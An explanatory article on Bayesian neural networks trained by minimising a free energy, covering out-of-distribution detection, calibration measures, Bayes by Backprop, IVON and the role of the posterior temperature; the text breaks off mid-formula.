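# Bayesian neural networks trained on a free energy: posterior ensembles, the temperature, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

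## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and what is a Bayesian neural network?

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) instead of a single value for each. Sampling from this distribution yields many networks that fit the training data reasonably well. Their predictions are averaged because the data never fully determine which of them is right. One way to train a Bayesian neural network is to minimise a free energy, which is the expected error on the training data plus a penalty for moving away from an initial distribution. Interest in the approach comes partly from the overconfidence of ordinary networks, which *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) lists among the main obstacles to their wider use.

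Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) give an example of this overconfidence in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it an image from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. None of the ten classes fits a house number, yet the classifier assigned one of them a probability of 0.99. It assigned 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the probability alone barely distinguished the unfamiliar image from the familiar one.

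This can happen because of the classifier's last step. For each class k the network computes a number called a logit, f_k(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p(y = k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x)). These always sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of the above". The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that separates cats from dogs, which may confidently misclassify an airplane if the airplane has the features that tell the two animals apart.

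Confident errors are dangerous because other software acts on them. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe deployed vision systems that accept confident predictions automatically and pass on only the uncertain ones, so nobody checks a confident error. In eye clinics, software meant for retinal images sometimes receives chest X-rays or photographs of the outer eye, and according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), it may still return a probability of disease. Attackers can also deliberately produce inputs that cause confident errors. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) cites 2015 work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on high-confidence predictions for unrecognisable images, as well as an attack that generates overconfident examples to fool classifiers.

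### Defining out-of-distribution inputs

An input is in-distribution if it follows the distribution of the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. This definition is imprecise because nobody knows the true distribution of, say, cat photographs; we only have a finite sample from it. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that no universal mathematical definition marks a single input as OOD, and that nobody can derive guarantees for a detector without one. Their working definition includes points that are improbable under the input distribution p(x) and points where p(x) is zero. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) instead defines the term for data sets, calling test data OOD when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. A test set with an unusual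 proportion of cats is therefore OOD under this definition, even if each photograph in it could have come from the training set. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, describes "a continuum of interpretations".

Much of the disagreement concerns two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, like the airplane shown to the cat-dog classifier, and none of the classifier's available answers is correct. *COOkeD* (2025) counts shifted versions of known classes as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should be able to handle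 them. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), count a dog of a breed missing from the training set as OOD. A detector that accepts the unfamiliar breed as in-distribution is therefore correct under *COOkeD*'s definition but not under the lecture notes' definition, so a detection result means little without knowing which kind of shift the test contained.

Researchers also separate near from far OOD inputs. In *COOkeD*, near inputs show a new class in a familiar visual style, while far inputs also differ in style. Valdenegro-Toro instead defines near and far by the distance to the training data in the network's internal features. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the photographs of CIFAR-100 (similar small pictures, other classes) are near, and the handwritten digits of MNIST are far. Far inputs are usually easier to detect, but Li and colleagues found an exception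 in pictures of textures, a standard far test for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On striped textures, detection scores based on the classifier's outputs did about as well as chance.

A developer who knows which unfamiliar inputs to expect can simply train a filter on examples of them. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* used 39 hand-made image features to distinguish retinal photographs from other images with at least 98.5% accuracy, although the other images in its tests were of kinds already present in training. This approach does not extend far beyond the kinds of input used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" class of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but had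 trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Bayesian neural networks are of interest for the harder case in which nobody knows beforehand what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

### From one network to a distribution over networks

Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the average error on the training data. It ends with one setting of the weights, usually one of many that would have worked. Arbel and colleagues explain that even a simple network can reproduce any labelling of its training examples once it has more adjustable parameters than examples. The image classifier that Gogulapati (2026) trained on 45,000 pictures in *ShiftGuard* has 11,173,962 parameters, so the training data alone cannot determine its weights.

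The Bayesian approach keeps all the settings and gives each a weight according to its plausibility. Write θ for a complete setting of the network's weights and D for the training data, with inputs x_i and labels y_i. The prior p(θ) is the distribution over settings before the data are taken into account, and very often it is a bell curve around zero for every weight. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels, ∏ p(y_i | x_i, θ). Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior:

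p(θ | D) ∝ ∏ p(y_i | x_i, θ) · p(θ)

To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Suppose only two settings of the weights exist, A and B, each with a prior probability of one half. If A gives the training labels a probability of 0.03 and B gives them 0.01, the posterior is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. For an unfamiliar image, network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and network B gives it 0.10. The averaged prediction is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.76, which is much less certain than the prediction from A alone. With millions of weights, nobody can compute the integral exactly, so practical methods approximate the posterior, for instance by minimising a free energy.

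These approximations need a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a weight distribution q and a prior p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(θ) log [q(θ) / p(θ)] dθ

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the example with A and B, the divergence from posterior to prior is 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 with natural logarithms. In the opposite direction it is about 0.14. The order of the arguments matters, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

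A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data. For example, a blurred photograph may not contain enough information to identify the animal, and more training examples would not help. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which network is right, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Only epistemic uncertainty is obviously connected with unfamiliar inputs. A photograph of two objects can be familiar and still leave the label open. Li and colleagues found that predictions are markedly more uncertain for ImageNet pictures to which several labels apply than for other ImageNet pictures. A detector that reacts to any kind of uncertainty will raise false alarms on these multi-label pictures.

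Using Bayesian neural networks as detectors relies on the hypothesis that plausible networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Two networks with high posterior probability must both do well on the training images, so they should give similar answers on similar images. On other images, the training data don't force them to agree, but this doesn't guarantee that they will disagree. D'Angelo and Henning treat the hypothesis as an assumption that may fail even for the exact posterior.

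### Measuring calibration and detection

Testing the hypothesis and judging the predictions requires several measures. Two of them compare a classifier's probabilities with the true labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, averaged over the test inputs. Lower is better for both.

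The other two measures concern detection. Both use a score that is meant to be higher for OOD inputs, such as one minus the confidence. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) treats in-distribution inputs as the positives. It is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

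This example uses a cat-dog classifier, four familiar images and two unfamiliar ones. The last column shows each confidence moved halfway towards 0.5, the lowest value possible with two classes.

| Image | Top class correct? | Confidence | Confidence after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 1 | yes | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Familiar 2 | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Familiar 3 | yes | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Familiar 4 | no | 0.60 | 0.55 |
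| Unfamiliar 1 | no correct class | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Unfamiliar 2 | no correct class | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ECE is computed here with two bins, split at a confidence of 0.75. The two familiar predictions in the upper bin have an average confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 50%, a gap of 0.44. The two in the lower bin average 0.62, also at 50% accuracy, a gap of 0.12. The ECE is therefore 0.28. The NLL is 0.98, and most of it comes from the second image, whose correct label received a probability of only 0.08. The AUROC is 0.75, because the unfamiliar image has the lower confidence in six of the eight possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. Accepting at least 95% of four familiar images means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.60. One of the two unfamiliar images passes it, so the FPR95 is 50%.

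After the shrinking, the ECE falls to 0.14 and the NLL to 0.73, while the AUROC and the FPR95 do not change. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the shrinking preserves, whereas calibration depends on their values. A classifier can therefore become much better calibrated without detecting any more unfamiliar inputs, so Gogulapati reports calibration and detection separately.

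Good calibration on familiar inputs also does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones. Valdenegro-Toro repeated a 2019 experiment that used increasingly corrupted test images. The ECE rose with the severity of the corruption for several methods of estimating uncertainty, though it rose least for ensembles. When an input belongs to a new class, comparing confidence with accuracy is no longer meaningful, because every answer is wrong and any confidence is too high.

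AUROC figures also need care, because the same measure is used for different tasks. Gogulapati's AUROC of 0.923 for plain confidence measures how well it separates wrong answers from right ones on familiar images, which is a different task from OOD detection. Even a high AUROC for OOD detection can still leave mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits with an approximate Bayesian method and tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still gave some of the clothing very low uncertainty.

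### A different "free energy"

One of the best-known detection scores has a confusingly similar name. The free energy score of Liu and colleagues uses the logits of a single trained network:

E(x) = −T log Σ_i exp(f_i(x) / T)

A higher energy suggests an OOD input. (Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes give the opposite rule, which does not fit the formula.) The energy depends on the overall level of the logits, while the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 10 and 5 therefore give the same confidence as logits of 5 and 0, 0.993, but their energies at T = 1 are about −10 and −5. The house number and the CIFAR-10 photograph had confidences of 0.99 and 1.0, and energies of −7.11 and −11.19.

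Across six OOD collections, the energy score lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. On the house numbers, the FPR95 improved but the AUROC became slightly worse, so the choice of measure can decide which score looks better. The gains do not carry over to every setting. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet with several output-based scores, including the energy score, and found an average FPR95 above 60%.

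The free energy used to train a Bayesian neural network is defined for a distribution over weights and has one value for the whole training set, whereas the score of Liu and colleagues has a value for each input. They also fine-tune networks with a penalty on this score, using additional outlier images, but this still produces a single network. The temperature T in their score rescales the outputs of a network whose weights are already fixed. The temperature β in the Bayesian training objective changes which weights the network learns, because it sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the prior.

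## How does minimising a free energy yield a posterior over weights?

The free energy gives every candidate distribution q over the network's weights a single number, and training looks for the q with the lowest one. Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, write it as

F(q) = E_q[L(θ)] + β KL(q ‖ p)

Here L(θ) = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, θ) is the negative log-likelihood summed over all training examples, and E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The complexity term KL(q ‖ p) is the KL divergence from q to the prior p, and the temperature β multiplies it. Minimising the expected loss alone would concentrate q on the networks that fit the training data best, while minimising the complexity term alone would make q equal to the prior.

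### Deriving the minimiser

Suppose that q may be any distribution at all. Dividing the free energy by β and writing out the KL divergence puts everything under one average:

F(q)/β = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ) + L(θ)/β]

The last two terms together are minus the logarithm of p(θ) exp(−L(θ)/β). This product is never negative, but its integral over all θ, written Z, is generally not one. Dividing by Z turns it into a proper distribution:

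q*(θ) = p(θ) exp(−L(θ)/β) / Z

Substituting q* back into the free energy gives

F(q) = β KL(q ‖ q*) − β log Z

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The free energy is therefore lowest at q = q*, where it equals −β log Z.

At β = 1, the factor exp(−L(θ)) is the likelihood, so the minimiser is exactly the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Z is then p(D), the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior, which statisticians call the evidence. Since F(q) cannot fall below −log p(D), −F(q) is a lower bound on the log evidence. It is therefore called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and maximising it is the same as minimising the free energy.

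We can check this with the earlier example of two equally probable settings of the weights, A and B. Their likelihoods of 0.03 and 0.01 correspond to losses of 3.51 and 4.61.

| q(A) | q(B) | Expected loss | KL to prior | Free energy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.06 | 0 | 4.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.78 | 0.13 | 3.91 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 3.51 | 0.69 | 4.20 |

The Bayesian posterior, 0.75 and 0.25, has the lowest free energy, 3.91, which is −log 0.02, where 0.02 is the average of the two probabilities. At β = 2 the minimiser is closer to the prior, at 0.63 and 0.37.

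This view of Bayes' rule is older than its use in neural networks. *Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference* (2022) traces it to 1975 papers by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan, and to Zellner's 1988 account of Bayes' theorem as an optimal rule for processing information. *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Variational Tempered Posteriors for Markov Models* (2021) states the Donsker-Varadhan identity, by which log E_p[exp(h)] is the largest value of E_q[h] − KL(q ‖ p) over all distributions q. Setting h = −L/β gives the result above.

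### Energy, entropy and temperature

The name comes from statistical physics. A physical system, such as a gas in a box, has many possible states, each with an energy E_i. If r_i is the probability of state i, the Helmholtz free energy at temperature T is, in suitable units,

F = Σ_i r_i E_i − T Σ_i r_i log(1/r_i)

The second sum is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the states. Concentrating the probability on a few low-energy states lowers the average energy but also lowers the entropy, and the temperature T sets how much weight the entropy gets relative to the energy. The Boltzmann distribution, in which r_i is proportional to exp(−E_i/T), minimises the free energy.

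For a neural network, a state is a setting of all the weights, and its energy is the training loss. The complexity term contains the entropy, because KL(q ‖ p) equals minus the entropy of q minus the average of log p(θ). Minimising it therefore favours a wide q, but only where the prior also puts probability. Raising β, like heating the gas, moves more probability to high-energy states, which here are networks that fit the training data less well. The physical formula contains no prior, so the match is exact only when the prior is uniform.

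Notation varies between fields. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) also uses these Boltzmann-like distributions, with β as an inverse temperature, so a larger β there means a colder distribution.

### From message lengths to Bayes by Backprop

The objective entered neural networks through data compression. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagine a sender who knows the inputs and labels of a training set and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, followed by corrections to its outputs, so that the receiver can reconstruct the labels. Precise weights take many bits to send, but the sender can use random bits to draw the weights from a distribution q. After decoding the labels, the receiver can rerun the learning algorithm, work out q and recover those random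 bits, so they do not count towards the message length. The net length of the weights is then exactly KL(q ‖ p), and minimising the total message length is equivalent to minimising the free energy at β = 1.

Hinton and van Camp tested this on a problem with very little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each. They had 105 training cases and a network with 521 weights. Without a penalty, the network's squared error on test molecules was 0.967 of the error from always guessing the average. Training with noisy weights reduced this to 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 from weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of the weights.

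Their method relied on exact formulas that exist only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, replaced the formulas with random samples from q, which made the approach usable for most networks. On a speech recognition task, a network with 139,536 weights misrecognised 23.8% of phonemes when trained this way, compared with 27.1% when trained ordinarily. Graves still needed an approximation to compute how the loss changes with the variances of the weights. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed that approximation with an algorithm called Bayes by Backprop. On handwritten digits it performed about as well as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

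### One training step

No computer can store an arbitrary distribution over millions of weights, so Bayes by Backprop restricts q to a simple family. In the mean-field approximation, each weight θ_j has an independent Gaussian with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j, so training learns two numbers per weight instead of one. Because F(q) = β KL(q ‖ q*) − β log Z holds for any q, the member of the family with the lowest free energy also has the smallest KL divergence to q*. It may still differ considerably from q*, since independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights, and the difference can affect calibration and detection.

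A standard deviation must stay positive, so the algorithm sets σ_j = log(1 + exp(ρ_j)) and adjusts ρ_j, which can be any number. With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and standard deviation s, one step on the whole training set goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε_j for every weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one.
2. Form the weights θ_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j.
3. Run the training examples through this network and compute the loss L(θ). Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients, then gives g_j, the rate at which the loss changes with θ_j.
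4. Compute the complexity term from its closed formula, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_j [log(s/σ_j) + (σ_j² + μ_j²)/(2s²) − 1/2], and add β times this to the loss.
5. Compute the gradient for each mean, g_j + β μ_j/s², and for each standard deviation, g_j ε_j + β(σ_j/s² − 1/σ_j). Move μ_j and ρ_j a small distance in the direction that lowers the free energy.

For example, suppose a weight has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, with a prior of s = 1 and β = 1. If the noise is ε = 1, the sampled weight is 0.7. If the loss increases with this weight at a rate of g = 2, the gradient for the mean is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so a step size of 0.01 lowers the mean to 0.475. For the standard deviation, the loss contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and the complexity term contributes 0.2 − 5 = −4.8. The loss alone would reduce σ, because the noise moved the weight in the direction that increases the loss, but the complexity term is larger, so σ rises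 slightly to 0.201.

The second step separates the noise from μ and σ, which is known as the reparameterisation trick. Because the random numbers do not depend on anything the network learns, ordinary backpropagation can compute gradients through the sampling step. Any single gradient is noisy, but the average over many draws is correct.

The original algorithm instead estimates the complexity term from the sampled weights, because Blundell and colleagues preferred a prior that mixes a narrow and a wide Gaussian, for which the term has no simple formula. When they could compare the two methods, the estimate performed no better or worse than the formula.

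### IVON

Bayes by Backprop has not scaled well to large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, mention noisy gradients among the proposed causes. They minimise the same kind of free energy, also with an independent Gaussian for each weight, using an optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). IVON closely resembles the widely used optimiser Adam, which sets its step sizes using running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. IVON replaces the average of squared gradients with an estimate of the curvature h, which describes how sharply the average loss bends as the weight changes.

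At each step, IVON samples weights θ from the current Gaussians, as Bayes by Backprop does, and computes an ordinary gradient ĝ at the sampled weights. It then estimates the curvature of each weight as

ĥ = ĝ · (θ − μ) / σ²

To see why this works, suppose the loss is quadratic around μ with curvature c. The gradient at θ then includes the term c(θ − μ). Multiplying by (θ − μ)/σ² and averaging over the noise gives c, because the average of (θ − μ)² is σ². IVON needs only one extra multiplication per weight, whereas an earlier method squared the gradient of every training example separately, which could double the computation needed for training.

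After updating its running averages of ĝ and ĥ, IVON moves the mean by a step proportional to (g + δμ)/(h + δ), where g is the averaged gradient and δ is a weight-decay constant that plays the role of the prior. The standard deviation needs no gradient of its own. For N training examples and β = 1, it follows directly from the curvature:

σ = 1 / √(N(h + δ))

The more strongly a weight affects the loss, the smaller its standard deviation. With 50,000 examples and h + δ = 0.02, σ is about 0.03. Individual estimates ĥ can be negative, so the update of h contains a correction term that keeps h + δ positive and the square root real.

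Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a GPT-2 language model with 773 million parameters from scratch. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, was 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW, a variant of Adam. A ResNet-50 image classifier trained with IVON on ImageNet reached an accuracy of 77.5% with an ECE of 0.022, compared with 75.2% and 0.066 for AdamW and 76.6% and 0.038 for plain stochastic gradient descent.

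The near-equal computation applies to training with one sampled network per step. The ImageNet figures for IVON average the predictions of 64 sampled networks, which takes 64 times as much computation per prediction. A single network with each weight set to its mean was almost as accurate, at 77.3%, but its ECE was 0.035, so most of the calibration gain over stochastic gradient descent came from the averaging. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers that rescales signals inside the network. Other researchers have since adopted IVON as a ready-made tool. For example, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) applies it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input.

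### How scaling sets the temperature by accident

The free energy uses the summed loss, but deep-learning software usually averages the loss over examples. A programmer who adds the complexity term to this average with a coefficient κ minimises

(1/N) E_q[L(θ)] + κ KL(q ‖ p) = (1/N) {E_q[L(θ)] + κN KL(q ‖ p)}

The overall factor 1/N does not affect which q minimises the free energy, so the temperature is β = κN. With 50,000 training images, setting κ = 1 gives β = 50,000. Standard Bayesian inference has β = 1, which requires κ = 1/50,000.

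This error leaves the posterior close to the prior. At β = N, the factor exp(−L(θ)/β) is exp(−average loss), so the whole training set counts only as much as a single example. If two networks are equally probable under the prior and one has an average loss 0.1 lower, Bayes' rule makes that network e^5000 times as probable as the other after 50,000 images. With β = 50,000, it is only e^0.1, or about 1.1, times as probable.

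Minibatches are another source of error. Training normally splits the data into M minibatches and updates the weights after each one. Graves explains that the complexity term must then be multiplied by 1/M, because the sender in the compression story transmits the weights only once for the whole data set. This factor is correct if the code sums the loss within each batch, but if the code averages the loss, the correct factor is 1/N. The table shows the resulting temperature for 50,000 images in 500 batches of 100.

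| Loss within each batch | Coefficient of the KL | Resulting β |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | 1/500 | 1 |
| Summed | 1 | 500 |
| Averaged | 1/50,000 | 1 |
| Averaged | 1/500 | 100 |
| Averaged | 1 | 50,000 |

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore recommend starting with a KL weight of one over the number of training examples or one over the number of batches, depending on how the software implements the layers. They call this weight β, so a small β in their work can correspond to β = 1 in the free energy above. KL weights from different papers are comparable only when the papers also report how the loss was scaled.

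In IVON, Shen and colleagues multiply the average loss by λ and leave the complexity term unweighted, so β = N/λ. They usually set λ = N, which gives β = 1. The precision of the prior (one over its variance) is δλ, so changing λ with δ fixed changes both the prior and β.

The complexity term can be spread unevenly over the batches. Blundell and colleagues got good results by giving about half of it to the first batch of each pass through the data, a quarter to the second, and so on. The shares add up to one, so β is still 1 over the whole pass.

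### KL annealing

KL annealing starts training with β at or near zero and gradually raises it, usually to one. The technique goes back to Hinton and van Camp. When they applied the full penalty from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal, and the network output the average of the training targets whatever the input. This solution lowered the free energy easily because the weights held almost no information, and the optimiser rarely escaped from it. They therefore started with a coefficient of 0.05 and raised it to 1 in twelve stages, with 100 updates at each intermediate stage. This schedule produced the test error of 0.286 reported above.

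The useless solution had a lower free energy than the useful ones, which Hinton and van Camp called "a serious embarrassment". In their experiment, annealing improved the predictions by leading training to a higher free energy. Part of the problem may have been that they also adjusted the prior during training, which gives identical weights an especially short encoding. Blundell and colleagues also tried adjusting the prior, but this made results worse, so they kept it fixed.

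Toure and Stephens still use annealing, for stability, and Zhang (2024), in the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describes it as a temperature that rises from zero to one during optimisation. Annealing differs from choosing a low temperature for the final posterior. If β ends at one, the final objective is the standard Bayesian free energy, and the earlier values only influence which solution the optimiser reaches. A schedule that stops at 0.1 minimises a different free energy. If β starts at exactly zero, the complexity term that keeps the standard deviations from shrinking towards zero is initially absent.

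### A bound on test error

The derivation from Bayes' rule justifies only β = 1. PAC-Bayes theory provides a second justification, which does not fix the temperature. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the theory gives upper limits on a network's error on new data, which hold with high probability. Let r(θ) be the average loss of a network on its N training examples and R(θ) its expected loss on new examples from the same distribution. For a network chosen before seeing the data, r(θ) is usually close to R(θ). Training selects networks for their low r(θ), so r(θ) is no longer a reliable estimate of R(θ).

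PAC-Bayes bounds compensate by charging for the distance between q and a prior chosen in advance. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, considers losses between 0 and some maximum C. For any fixed λ > 0, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of training data, every distribution q satisfies

E_q[R(θ)] ≤ E_q[r(θ)] + [KL(q ‖ p) + log 20]/λ + λC²/(8N)

*Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) introduces λ as a multiplier on the gap between test and training loss. Applying the Donsker-Varadhan identity to this product gives the KL divergence, and a standard inequality bounds the remaining term. Multiplying the two terms that depend on q by N gives N E_q[r(θ)] + (N/λ) KL(q ‖ p). This is a free energy with β = N/λ, so the distribution q* for that temperature also minimises the bound.

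This argument does not single out β = 1. Suppose there are 50,000 examples, each error counts as a loss of one, and q has a complexity term of 5,000. At β = 1, the bound allows the test error to exceed the training error by at most 0.225. At β = 0.1 or β = 10, the allowed gap is greater than one, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed one. The best temperature, 1/β, is about 1.1 for this q and would be about 3.5 for a distribution with a complexity term of 500.

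For large networks, such bounds are often too loose to be informative. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) reports the first informative bounds for networks with millions of parameters and far fewer training examples, obtained by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound directly. Toure and Stephens computed bounds for a network that processes time series. With an independent Gaussian for every weight, the bound was uninformative in every configuration they tried. It became informative only when they restricted the weight matrices to a much simpler form with fewer free parameters. According to *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015), an approximation to q* from a simple family can still converge to the best possible predictions as fast as q* does, provided that the KL divergence between the two stays small enough.

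Alquier's bound also does not apply directly to the negative log-likelihood, which has no maximum. More importantly for detection, the bound assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A PAC-Bayes bound therefore does not guarantee how a network will behave on OOD inputs.

### Generalised Bayes

Bayes' rule assumes that the likelihood correctly describes how the labels arise, which is rarely true of a neural network. Generalised Bayes drops this assumption. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri and colleagues (2013) update a prior using any loss function that connects the data to the quantity of interest. The result has the same form as q*, with the chosen loss in place of the negative log-likelihood, and it agrees with Bayes' rule when the true likelihood is known. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) goes further, treating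 the loss, the divergence and the family of permitted distributions as separate choices. Zhang uses the same framework to describe standard Bayesian inference, posteriors at other temperatures and many PAC-Bayes bounds as cases of one minimisation problem. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes this growing field under the name "Post-Bayes".

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, give a reason to keep the KL divergence as the penalty even when the loss is open to choice. They require that solving unrelated parts of a problem together give the same result as solving each part separately. Within a broad class of divergences, only constant multiples of the KL divergence meet this condition. The resulting update rule also gives the same distribution whether two batches of data are used one after the other or both at once.

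McAlinn and Takanashi nevertheless warn against reading every such distribution as a statement of belief. They prove that it is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for the given prior only if exp(−L/β) is a likelihood, up to a factor that does not depend on the weights. Even when L is the negative log-likelihood, posteriors at temperatures other than β = 1 usually do not meet this condition. At β = 0.5, for example, exp(−L/β) squares each probability. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.82, but if it gives them 0.5 each, the squares add up to 0.5. No common factor makes both totals equal to one. Zhang argues that posteriors at these other temperatures are still valid Bayesian posteriors, but for a different combination of likelihood and prior, so the two results are compatible.

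When no likelihood justifies the distribution, McAlinn and Takanashi regard it as a decision rule for choosing networks at random in a way that balances low loss against closeness to the prior. No probability model then fixes the temperature at one, so the user has to calibrate it.

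## What does the temperature change?

The temperature β sets how much the training data count relative to the prior. The minimiser of the free energy is proportional to p(θ) exp(−L(θ)/β), so β = 0.1 gives the same posterior as standard Bayesian inference on a data set with ten copies of every training example. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) describes low temperatures as overcounting the data for this reason. At β = 10, each example counts as a tenth of an example.

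*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) shows that, when the network predicts numbers with Gaussian noise, multiplying the complexity term by a temperature β has the same effect as multiplying the assumed noise variance by β. Training at β = 10 is therefore equivalent to assuming that the labels' noise variance is ten times as large.

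### The limits of β

As the temperature β grows, exp(−L(θ)/β) approaches one for every setting of the weights θ, so the posterior approaches the prior. In the limit, networks sampled from the posterior do not depend on the data.

As β approaches zero, only the networks with the lowest training loss keep any probability. Researchers often describe this as a collapse onto a single network, whose copies then agree on every input. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, say this of the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian around one trained network and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. For a single weight with a Gaussian prior of variance s², the width is

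variance = 1 / (c/β + 1/s²)

where c is the curvature of the summed loss. If c is positive, the variance goes to zero with β. If the loss does not depend on the weight at all, c is zero and the variance stays at s² however small β becomes. The same holds for combinations of weights, so the ensemble collapses onto one network only if the data constrain every combination. Networks with more weights than training examples usually have many combinations that the data leave open, and sampled networks can still disagree on inputs where these matter. Pitas and Arbel also use a simpler approximation that gives all weights the same variance, based on their average curvature. That variance does shrink to zero, so the approximation can decide whether the networks end up agreeing everywhere.

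Between the two limits, the average prediction and the disagreement can respond at different temperatures. Zhang and Randrianarisoa studied wide networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, using a mean-field approximation. At β = 1, the data have no effect on this approximation once the network is wide enough, so they lowered β as the number of hidden units M grew. In their simulation, the prior at the test input had a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, while the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network had a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25. For very wide networks, a β well above 1/√M left the mean and variance at their prior values. Between 1/√M and 1/M, the mean moved to 2.05, the prediction of ordinary least squares, but the variance stayed near 0.5. Well below 1/M, the variance vanished. They prove that no temperature schedule of this kind recovers both the mean and the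 variance of the exact posterior.

### Two kinds of tempering

Many papers apply a temperature to the prior as well as the likelihood. With S(q) for the entropy of q, the complexity term is −S(q) − E_q[log p(θ)], and the two objectives are

F_β(q) = E_q[L(θ)] − β E_q[log p(θ)] − β S(q)

F_T(q) = E_q[L(θ)] − E_q[log p(θ)] − T S(q)

β multiplies both the entropy and the pull towards the prior, whereas T multiplies only the entropy. The corresponding minimisers are

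q_β(θ) ∝ p(θ) exp(−L(θ)/β)

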